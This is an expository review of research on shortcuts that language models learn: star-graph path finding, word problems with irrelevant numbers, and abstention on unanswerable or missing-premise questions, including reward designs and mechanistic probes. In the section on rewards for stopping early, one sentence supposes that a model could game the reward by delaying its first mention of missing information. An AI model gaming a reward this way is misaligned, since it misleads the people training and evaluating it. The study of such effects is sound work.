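In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the cheat by changing the graph. In their binary-tree task, the path branches at every node before the goal, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token training had stayed at 50% accuracy on two-armed star graphs however much data they used, but on the trees it began to work and improved with more data.

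Bachmann and Nagarajan's account and Frydenlund's both predict this. The model only has to look one edge back from the goal at the last branching point, and two edges back at the branching point before it. The tree both removes the opportunity to copy and provides a series of easier problems, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Huang and colleagues also trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at each position, though the models still wrote one token at a time when tested. Predicting one extra token was enough to reach 100% on the two-armed star graphs with 500,000 training examples. It also helped on most of the tree experiments, where there was no cheat to remove, so it does more than prevent copying. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer suggests that the extra prediction trains the first layer to locate the goal, so that the second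 layer can find the node before the goal.

### Training on later tokens

Several proposals from 2025 give the model information about later parts of the answer during training. The simplest changes only the data. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a stretch of the later path and inserted it between special markers before the first step. In the example above, a training answer might become "12, [3, 66], 40, 3, 66, 22". They mixed these examples with ordinary ones and trained an unmodified network with standard teacher forcing.

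A model trained this way has to predict node 3 or 66 when the only earlier node in the answer is the start, so it can't copy either from the previous step. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on graphs with two arms and five-node paths, and from 5% to 100% with 20 arms, even when the model wrote the path without an inserted stretch.

Longer paths were harder. With two arms and ten-node paths, models that wrote the answer directly still scored only 50–52%. When the model first wrote its own stretch of the later path, the version trained on stretches of varying length and position did best, at 91%. The version that always used the same stretch reached 57%.

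Other proposals change what the model has to predict. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), the model also learns to predict the order of upcoming tokens, much as in Frydenlund's ranking method. This was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms and five-node paths. Multi-token prediction had succeeded on graphs with two arms, but predicting four tokens at once failed on these larger graphs.

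Hu and colleagues had earlier added a second network that reads the end of the answer backwards, and trained the model to predict the previous token as well as the next one. The model learned all three graph shapes they tried, including one with two arms and 20-node paths. Without either the backward network or the previous-token prediction, it did no better than guessing. The backward network receives an empty input at test time, so it can't reveal which arm contains the goal.

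Scores from different papers are hard to compare because some groups generate new graphs throughout training and others reuse a fixed set. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the original 200,000 graphs and cites this difference in training data to explain why its results for Hu and colleagues' method differ from the published ones. A method that succeeds with unlimited new graphs may therefore fail with the original data.

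### The same graph in the weights

A later study by one of the task's designers and colleagues found that the first step can be learned by itself. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) used one very large star graph instead of a new graph in each prompt. The model memorised the graph's edges during training, and the prompt contained only the goal. The model trained on the paths to some goals and was tested on the rest.

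Transformers and Mamba models both learned to find unseen paths on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100% accuracy. They succeeded even when every path-finding example in training asked for only the first node. The same kind of training had failed when the graph was in the prompt.

The reason seems to be how the networks stored the edges. They represent each node as a list of numbers, and after training, the lists for the first and last nodes of the same arm were unusually similar. A network could then find the right arm by comparing the goal with the start's neighbours, without tracing the edges one by one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not fully explain why networks organise their memory this way. But the result shows that the original failure depends on where the graph is stored as well as on the training objective.

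### Larger language models

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far language models can trace an arm of a star graph without writing out intermediate steps. They trained each model on graphs of one size and asked only for the first node, so the model had no earlier answer to copy.

A small transformer trained from scratch learned the task with three nodes after the start on each arm, but failed with four, the shortest length Bachmann and Nagarajan tested. Far larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained further on the task, managed five nodes but not six. Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4, but when they gave it worked examples and turned off its written reasoning, it did better than chance with up to seven nodes.

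Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, yet some models trained on shorter arms could handle those lengths, so the method was harder to learn than to use. Xu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead because the training data mixed short and long searches.

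The limit disappeared when models could write out the path backwards from the goal before answering. They then solved 20-step graphs after only 20 weight updates. Current language models often reason in writing before they answer, so the star-graph failure may not affect them in the same way. Written reasoning helps here because it orders the steps so that each is easy to find from the last. Other kinds of intermediate writing may not do this, as Frydenlund's failed notes show.

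## Word problems in which every number is needed

The people who write arithmetic problems for school textbooks follow a convention that works much like the rule in a program that generates problems. They state the numbers the solution uses and very few others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* that most datasets of word problems contain only the necessary information. The training data in *DAGGER* (2026), a study of word problems in Bangla, averaged 0.21 irrelevant quantities per problem. The convention therefore has exceptions and is only a near-invariant.

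A made-up problem shows the shortcut this allows:

> A baker makes 24 rolls in the morning and 18 in the afternoon. How many rolls does she make altogether?

A model can take a shortcut by combining all the numbers with the operation the wording suggests. "Altogether" suggests addition, which gives the correct answer, 24 + 18 = 42. Adding the sentence "Each roll weighs 60 grams" turns the problem into a constraint-violating probe, because it now contains a number that isn't needed. The answer is still 42, but the shortcut gives 24 + 18 + 60 = 102.

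Many problems take more than one operation, so the shortcut becomes looser, such as "every number must go into the calculation somewhere". A solver can still answer many of these problems correctly without understanding what they ask. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reports that in two older collections of word problems, models still answered 60–80% correctly after researchers had deleted the question.

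### Pupils and the captain's age

Children use the same shortcut. In most accounts of how to solve word problems, pupils first work out what is happening in the story and then turn it into a calculation. In practice, many pupils skip the first step and go straight from the numbers and keywords to an equation.

In the best-known example, from a 1980 study, researchers told first- and second-graders that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Of these pupils, 78% calculated an answer from the two numbers, such as 26 + 10 = 36. Some may have known this made no sense but thought a maths lesson required a number. The study also cannot show whether pupils relied on the numbers being relevant or on the question having an answer, because the problem breaks both regularities.

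In 1994 Lieven Verschaffel and colleagues distinguished standard problems, which a pupil can solve just by calculating with the given numbers, from problematic ones, where the pupil also has to think about the real situation. In one of their problematic problems, pupils have to work out how many 1-metre planks Steve can get out of four planks of 2.5 metres. Multiplying gives 10, but each plank yields only two whole pieces, so the answer is 8. Because every number in this problem is needed, it tests whether pupils think about the planks rather than whether they can ignore a number.

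Strohmaier, Verschaffel and colleagues reviewed 213 studies of language models and found that the most popular collections consist mostly of standard problems. The most common collection, used by 146 of the studies, was GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school problems. They then gave 287 problems of various types to five OpenAI models, five times each, and graded the answers by hand.

The models scored between 86% and 100% on standard problems, and o3 made no mistakes. On 39 classic problems from research on pupils, almost all of them problematic, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 80% for GPT-5. On nonsensical problems, such as the captain's age problem, o3 still calculated an answer without comment 29% of the time.

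Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models do not make sense of word problems, and they suggest that training mostly on standard problems is part of the reason. Their test supports only the narrower claim that these models did worse when the answer depended on the story. They did not vary the training data, so the test cannot show whether it is part of the reason. Much of their argument about "sense" rests on the models producing text token by token, which the models also do when they answer correctly.

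### Adding an irrelevant clause

The most famous test of irrelevant numbers, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. In one version, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They thought the likely causes were pattern matching and training data that contained only the information needed for each solution.

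Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell when they changed only the numbers in a problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found this effect statistically significant in only 8 of 20 models and traced part of it to the new numbers being larger. This re-analysis concerns the changed numbers, so it doesn't settle how the added clauses affected accuracy.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the clause test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the original test, GPT-4o's accuracy had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0%. The original clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, of which GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 as truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which a reader might reasonably take into account.

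With all 945 clauses, the drop was almost the same as in the original paper. With only the 117 accepted clauses, the drops were between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. A second auditing model accepted 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that many of the "failures" were disagreements about what the problem meant. However, the audit may have removed the most distracting clauses too, since a clause that seems relevant is both more ambiguous and more tempting to use. Some clauses are tempting but unambiguous. In an example from Yang, Li and colleagues, Albert buys two large and two small pizzas, and the problem gives the number of slices in a large, a small and a medium pizza. The medium pizza's slices clearly shouldn't be counted, because he didn't buy one. A large set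 of clauses like this would be a fairer test.

Results for models that reason at length before answering depend on the kind of distraction. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models answered simple counting questions almost perfectly when the surrounding statements came from unrelated fields, however long the models reasoned. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used distractors that were harder to dismiss, on tasks other than school arithmetic, and found that among five answers to the same question, the longer ones were less accurate. Longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, though, because a model that is already confused may write more.

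In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) added sentences about uninvolved people to long word problems. Models could then overlook a statement they needed among the irrelevant ones. This differs from using a number they should have ignored, and the shortcut of using every number gives no reason to expect it.

### The same number in a harmless clause

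An added clause makes a problem longer, usually adds a number, and may suggest a calculation. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested these effects separately. For each GSM-Symbolic template, they chose a distracting clause from three proposed by Claude Opus 4.7. They then wrote two "filler" clauses, one that used the same number in a neutral description and one with no digits. They kept the lengths equal by adding words such as "indeed".

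The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each clause cost when the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no digits | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Neutral, same number as the distracting clause | 5.2 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Distracting | 17.1 | 15.6 | 30.3 |

Making the problems longer had almost no effect on accuracy, and adding a neutral number lowered it somewhat, but most of the drop depended on what the added clause was about. A model that used every number in its calculation would have done as badly with the neutral number as with the distracting one, so none of these models was using the shortcut in its simplest form. At most, they tended to use a number when the sentence around it resembled a step in a calculation.

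### Where the calculation goes wrong

Qu and Gomes then examined the inside of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, which every layer updates. They identified four stages in how this state changes. Take a problem in which ducks lay 16 eggs, their owner uses 3 and then 4 of them, and she sells the rest for $2 each:

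1. **Schema abstraction (up to layer 22).** The ducks and the owner's name fade from the state, leaving the relations between the quantities.
2. **Operation planning (up to layer 36).** The model settles on the operations, here (x − y − z) × u.
3. **Operand binding (layer 40).** The actual numbers go into the plan, giving (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
4. **Computation (up to layer 80).** The model works out the answer, 18.

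To find the stage that fails, they took 346 pairs of problems in which Llama solved the version with the neutral clause but failed the version with the distracting one. At a chosen layer, they replaced the model's internal state for the whole failed problem with its state for the solved version, then let the model continue. Doing this at layers up to 22 fully restored the score of the correct answer. At layer 36, it had only a tenth of that effect, because the model had already formed its plan from the original state. The error therefore arises while the model is planning the operations, before it fills in the numbers.

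The next step was to find the components responsible. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from some positions to others. Qu and Gomes collected 720 failures in which the written solution used the distracting number, and found the sentence where it first did so. They then calculated how much each head had contributed to starting that sentence by reading the distracting clause:

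contribution = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₘwₘ,

where m is the number of tokens in the clause, αᵢ is how strongly the head attends to token i, and wᵢ is how much the information it copies from there raises or lowers the score of the sentence's first token. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads pushed towards the sentence and 134 pushed against it.

Doubling the output of the 134 opposing heads, with no further training, led Llama to solve 51% of the problems it had failed. Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads from other layers led it to solve 19%, so nearly any disturbance fixes some failures. The 51% figure doesn't measure the effect on overall accuracy, because it excludes problems Llama had already solved.

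Doubling the 163 heads that pushed *towards* the distraction also helped, solving 33% of the failures. Qu and Gomes explain that doubling a head changes everything it does throughout the solution, whereas their formula measures only one direct effect. It would therefore be wrong to think that one set of heads causes the failures and the other prevents them.

Both sets of heads also help solve ordinary problems. When Qu and Gomes switched off all 297 heads, Llama solved 2% of the ordinary problems it had previously got right, compared with 98% when they switched off 297 random heads elsewhere. In 91% of the sampled failures, the model interpreted the problem correctly but used wrong operations or left some out. The figure was 10% with the random heads switched off.

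This is strong evidence that the heads matter for planning, but weaker evidence that these particular heads are special, since the random heads came from other layers rather than the same band. Doubling also worked less well in the other two models. The best result, in Gemma, was 0.15 above random heads.

### Did the training data cause it?

Qu and Gomes changed the model's internal workings but not its training data, so their experiments show where the error arises but not why the model is prone to it. Testing the effect of the regularity requires training the same model twice, once on problems with irrelevant numbers and once on problems without them.

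Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on 30,000 word problems each and varied how many irrelevant quantities the problems contained. To make each problem, their generator builds a network of quantities in which some depend on others, picks a route to the answer, and turns the network into sentences about shops. The irrelevant quantities are those off the route.

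| Irrelevant quantities in training | Tested without any | Tested with some |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| More | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% |
| A mixture of levels | 78.1% | 73.2% |

In the first row, every stated quantity in the training problems was needed, so the invariant was exact. That model scored 82% on test problems with the same invariant, but less than half that when the problems included irrelevant quantities. The model in the "many" row did just as well on clean problems and lost only about four points when irrelevant quantities were added. Since the copies started from the same model, the difference comes from the training problems. It is less clear why training with only a few irrelevant quantities made the model worse on clean problems.

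The result shows that the regularity can cause this weakness, at least in a small model trained on artificial text. The scores may overstate how often the final answers were wrong, because they count a solution as correct only if every step is valid. When Yang, Huang and colleagues tested larger models without training them, irrelevant quantities affected the final answers less than they affected the steps.

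*Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) tested a similar change with more natural problems, and the results were mixed. Training on problems with irrelevant numbers instead of clean ones raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on simple problems with irrelevant numbers from 36.1% to 50.8%, but lowered Llama-2-13B's from 62.3% to 60.7%. All three models improved on complex problems. However, the test sets had only 60 simple and 73 complex problems. The new training solutions also pointed out the irrelevant numbers, so the models received instruction as well as different problems.

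That dataset introduced a new regularity. To keep the added numbers irrelevant, its designers required them to have different physical units from the original ones. For example, one training problem includes the weight of a shop's bags of pet food, though the question is about the number of bags. A model could learn to discard whichever number has a different unit from the rest, and this would also work on the paper's sample test problems. It would fail on the problem about Albert's pizzas, where every number is a count of pizzas or slices.

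Mixing clean and distracting problems helped this study's models little, whereas moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels had made a large difference. The two experiments are too different to explain why their results diverged, but a few exceptions are clearly not always enough to prevent a shortcut.

Memorisation is another possible cause of the failures in large models. Malek and colleagues made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. Models that had solved the originals often failed the easy versions by repeating reasoning from the hard ones, and they did better when the same easy problem came with a different story. Memorisation explains these errors well but fits GSM-NoOp poorly, because the irrelevant clause leaves the correct solution unchanged. A model that repeated the memorised steps would ignore the new number and get the answer right.

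For large models, the causal claim is plausible but unproven. Their training text includes school problems in which every number is needed, but also plenty of other writing that contains many irrelevant numbers.

### A reasonable reading of the problem

Using every number may also be a sensible response to how people communicate. If a problem mentions that 4 of the 20 apricots on a tree are unusually small, a reader may assume the writer had a reason for including this, and so leave the small ones out of the count.

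In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) defend this kind of sensitivity in general. They argue that people write mathematics for other people, so choices that make no logical difference can still carry information. In their first experiment, GPT-4o wrote word problems for pairs of equivalent equations arranged differently, then tried to recover each equation from its problem. It returned the original arrangement 52% of the time and the reversed one only 0.2% of the time, so the wording of the problems reflected how the equations were arranged.

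The second experiment used ten mathematical rules and proofs, with the expressions in each rearranged in every possible order. For nine of the ten, four smaller models gave the usual order a higher probability than all or nearly all of the alternatives. Changing the wording or replacing the variable names with emojis made little difference overall, so the models had probably not just memorised the originals.

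Neither experiment involved irrelevant numbers, which Boguraev and colleagues mention only briefly as another case where the same principle might apply. The audit in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* is more direct evidence, because the models' accuracy fell with the ambiguous clauses but hardly at all with the clearly irrelevant ones. The audit also raises a doubt about the failures Qu and Gomes reported, because they too used clauses proposed by a Claude model and chose the ones plausible enough to distract. Some of the plans counted as wrong may therefore have followed from defensible readings of the problems.

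This defence is compatible with the idea that models learned a shortcut. Assuming that every number matters is reasonable because the near-invariant holds for most problems people write. Whether relying on it is a mistake depends on the task the designers had in mind. It is usually harmless in a textbook exercise, but an invoice or a medical record contains many numbers that are irrelevant to the question.

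Making it clear that some of the information may be irrelevant should change the answers of a model that was reading cooperatively, but not those of a model that cannot ignore a number. Mirzadeh and colleagues came close to this test when they put solved examples with similar irrelevant clauses in the prompt, and the models still struggled. That counts against the cooperative-reading defence for the models of 2024, although nobody can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous without having them.

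## Questions that always have an answer

School word problems nearly always have an answer, which may be one reason why pupils and language models calculate the captain's age. Many datasets for training models to answer questions have had the same property.

### Reading comprehension

In a reading comprehension test, a model gets a passage and a question and has to pick out the phrase in the passage that answers it. The best-known dataset of this kind is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. In version 1.1, all 87,599 training questions had an answer in the passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) pointed out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model therefore only had to choose the phrase that seemed most related to the question. It did not have to learn to check whether the passage supported that answer.

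One passage mentions the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer because the passage never names the treaty. A model that looks for a suitable name nearby might choose "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 unanswerable questions like this one. Paid workers wrote them to resemble the answerable questions and made sure each passage contained a plausible wrong answer.

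The usual score on SQuAD is F1, which measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the correct answer is "right and gray whales" and the model says "gray whales", P is 1, R is ½ and F1 is ⅔. On an unanswerable question, declining to answer scores 1 and any answer scores 0.

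A strong system of the time scored 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0, while people scored 91.2% and 89.5%. Before the second test, the system had trained on SQuAD 2.0, where a third of the training questions were unanswerable. The drop therefore shows that this system couldn't learn to identify unanswerable questions well even from 43,498 examples. It doesn't show how a model trained only on answerable questions would handle its first unanswerable one. On SQuAD 2.0, a system that declined every question would have scored 48.9%, and one that never declined could have scored at most 51.1%.

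### Breaking one invariant can create another

Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried generating unanswerable questions automatically. One method paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article, and another replaced words in the question with antonyms or similar names. The best system scored 83.0% and 89.6% when trained and tested on the two resulting datasets, compared with 67.6% on the matching set of human-written questions. The automatic methods probably left easily spotted patterns. For instance, the substituted paragraphs often had little to do with the question.

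People also leave patterns in the questions they write. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) trained a model to predict whether a question was answerable from the question alone. They used SQuAD 2.0 and two later datasets, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TyDi QA (questions in 11 languages).

| Dataset | Always predicting the commoner label | Question only | Question and text |
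|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

On SQuAD 2.0, the question-only model scored 63%, 13 points more than always predicting the same label. It gained about as much on the other two datasets. Asai and Choi nevertheless found the 63% surprisingly low and suggested that SQuAD 2.0's question writers had successfully imitated answerable questions.

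Some of these clues are legitimate. A search query containing "which of the following" but no list has no answer, whatever the text contains. In SQuAD 2.0, however, whether a question is answerable depends on the passage, so a clue in the question alone comes from how the workers wrote it. They sometimes inserted a negation, as in "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" A model could learn to treat "never" as a sign that a question has no answer.

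### Rewards for definite answers

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, learn mostly from problems with definite answers. In the simplest form of this training, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore gets p on average, while "I don't know" always gets 0, so guessing never scores worse.

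This becomes a problem when a question has a missing premise, meaning that it leaves out a fact needed to solve it. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The last 20 minutes cost $4, but the question doesn't give the rate for the first 16, so nobody can work out the total.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on such problems and other unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets. They made missing-premise problems by deleting everything before the final question in problems from maths and science tests. Two reasoning models declined to answer unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were trained from, even in maths and science. When one of the reasoning models was allowed to reason for longer,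 it became more accurate on solvable problems but declined unanswerable ones no more often, and less often on one dataset.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of solvable training problems from other effects of reasoning training. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, came closer to isolating it by training copies of the same model on different mixtures of problems. They scored how the models handled missing premises, giving most credit for asking about the missing fact. Reinforcement learning on solvable problems alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 8.7, while its accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 83.7% to 93.9%. When about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise and the reward favoured suitable responses, the score rose to 51.7. Because the reward and the problems changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to that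 rise. But the fall to 8.7 shows that training only on solvable problems can make a model worse at handling problems with missing premises.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

When a problem lacks a necessary premise, models often point this out in their reasoning and then answer as if they had the premise. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 noted the gap in 45.3% of unanswerable problems but declined to answer only 18.6%. It therefore noticed the gap and answered anyway in about 27% of cases, and never mentioned the gap in about 55%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model noted the gap in 52.9% of cases and declined to answer in 21.1%.

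Li and Gu, who also worked on that study, found that the smaller Qwen3-4B noticed defects more often. It identified a missing premise or similar defect in nearly four-fifths of unanswerable problems, then gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those. The studies used different models and test sets, and both relied on automated judges to read the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real.

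*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models identified the missing information, they needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to do so. Much of the rest may be redundant. In the paper's small experiment with 83 people, there was no clear difference between the time participants spent on answerable and unanswerable questions. The models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

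### Rewards for declining

The most direct remedy is to include missing-premise problems in training and reward the model for declining them. Gu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for solving a solvable problem or declining an unsolvable one, −1 for declining a solvable one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a problem has a probability q of lacking a premise, and the model would solve it with probability a if nothing were missing. The average rewards are

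declining: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,
answering: (1 − q)a.

For a model that solves every solvable problem (a = 1), declining is better once q exceeds ⅔. If every training problem is solvable, q is always 0 and declining is never better.

They compared this training with a prompt telling the model to check for missing information, and with their own method, Judge-Then-Solve. That method trains the model to state whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it is not.

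| Method | DeepSeek: unsolvable problems declined | DeepSeek: solvable problems correct | Qwen3: unsolvable problems declined | Qwen3: solvable problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt only | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Reward for declining | 52.7% | 90.3% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models declined more than 99% of the problems in which they noticed a gap. This follows largely from the format, which requires a model to stop once it has written that a problem is unanswerable. The Qwen3 model still failed to notice the gap in 27% of cases, where the stopping rule can't help.

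The plain reward did not make the models worse at hard solvable problems. Gu and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at each of 450 olympiad-style problems. The share solved at least once rose from 76.7% to 77.8% for DeepSeek and from 86.4% to 86.9% for Qwen3. These gains amount to only five problems and two problems, so they are better evidence that the reward did no harm than that it helped. Qwen3 also wrote about a fifth less.

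### Rewards for asking, and for stopping

Declining is often less helpful than explaining what is missing. Tong and colleagues therefore gave different rewards to five kinds of response. Applied to the payphone problem, they would look like this:

| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | What do the first 16 minutes cost per minute? | 1.0 |
| Answer conditionally | $4 plus 16 times the initial rate | 0.6 |
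| Decline | There isn't enough information. | 0.3 |
| Answer with a stated assumption | If the initial rate is 25 cents, $8 | −0.3 |
| Invent the fact silently | $8 | −1.0 |

To make the training problems, a language model broke each solvable problem into steps and drew a graph of which facts each step needed. The program then altered or removed a fact on the path to the answer and rewrote the problem to read naturally. The gap is harder to spot than when everything before the question is removed.

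After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7, only three points above the 48.7 of a model trained simply to say "I don't know". The score also used the same categories as the reward, which favours the model trained on that reward. Its advantage was clearer on solvable problems. It answered 91.5% of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 88.0% for the model trained to say "I don't know" and 93.9% for a model trained on solvable problems alone.

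Tsvilodub and colleagues instead rewarded models for stopping soon after they noticed a gap. Their reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · correct − 0.5 · (n − k)/n,

where "correct" is 1 if the model answered or declined correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and then correctly declines gets 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it gets about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention, but the trained models didn't do this.

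Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for a reward that simply penalised length. A reward for correctness alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the main benefit of the extra term was shorter reasoning. In all tests, the prompt included a warning that information might be missing, so the results may not hold without it.

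### Training on one example

In November 2026, Li and Gu reported that training on the payphone problem alone changed how models handled unanswerable questions in maths, history and science. Their method uses two copies of the same model. One copy receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The other gets no instruction, and training adjusts its next-token probabilities to match those of the instructed copy. The loss at each token is

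Σ P(v) · log(P(v)/T(v)),

where the sum covers every possible token v, P(v) is its probability in the copy being trained, and T(v) is its probability in the instructed copy. The loss is zero when the two copies agree. It is large when the trained copy favours a token that the instructed copy makes unlikely, such as one that begins an invented rate.

Training lasted ten updates, each based on 32 attempts at the problem. It used neither a correct answer nor a label marking the problem as unanswerable. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 other questions.

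| Training or prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Solvable questions correct | Solvable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Payphone problem with the missing rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| A solvable grade-school problem | 60.9% | 90.3% | 0.3% |
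| A request to answer a question, with no question given | 76.2% | 91.5% | 0.6% |

Restoring the missing sentence removed the gain. When the problem is solvable, both copies solve it, so training has little difference to reduce. This doesn't explain why another solvable problem raised abstention to 60.9%. That result suggests part of the effect can come from something other than a missing premise.

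The choice of unanswerable problem also mattered. Four other problems gave results between 80% and 83%, but two on which the copies barely disagreed gave almost no gain. Many of the 1,120 problems in the larger dataset were solvable, which makes the advantage over it less striking. Training on 672 unanswerable problems alone raised abstention to 83.4%.

### Was the skill absent, or present and unused?

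The likely explanation is that the model could already recognise many missing premises and that training changed what it did after noticing one. Ten updates on one arithmetic problem are unlikely to have taught it what a missing premise looks like in a history question. The effect of the instruction alone also supports this explanation, as does the finding by Gu and colleagues that their prompt worked about as well as their plain reward.

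Li and Gu also tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the original model's internal state. It scored 0.957, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The same probe scored 0.955 on the model trained with the payphone problem, so this information had hardly changed. But the rate at which the model noted a gap and answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

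A probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested whether models use such information by giving them impossible problems, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They found a direction in the models' internal state that separated these problems from solvable ones. Pushing the state along this direction made some models more likely to point out that a problem was invalid, and pushing it the other way made them less likely to. Random directions had little effect. The direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, so safety training hadn't connected the two. However, Du and Hu warn against treating impossible problems and problems with a missing premise alike.

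In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why models don't use the information. They measured how much each part of a model pushed its first word towards answering or declining, using ten models and three datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. The parts that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to overcome the push towards answering. A small classifier that read these parts separately made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference.

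It makes sense that these models have the skill but don't use it. Their early training text includes plenty of people saying that they don't have enough information. The problems that always have an answer come mainly in later training on maths and science, which can change a model's habits without erasing what it learned before. The small transformers that learned to count neighbours had no earlier training to draw on.

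But "present and unused" doesn't describe every failure. In about two-thirds of the cases where the DeepSeek model should have declined and didn't, it never mentioned a gap in its written reasoning. The one-example method also needs a model that already responds to the instruction. With Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, the method raised abstention from 53.5% to 64.1%, while the instruction alone reached 69.6%.

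The skill may also be narrower than checking whether the information supports an answer. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, points out that nearly all tests of unanswerable questions make them unanswerable by leaving out information. This is a new invariant, and a model can pass these tests by declining whenever it has nothing to calculate with. To break the invariant, Madiraju added unsupported statements to the questions in word problems. Some were useless for the calculation, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", and others supplied a usable price, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3".

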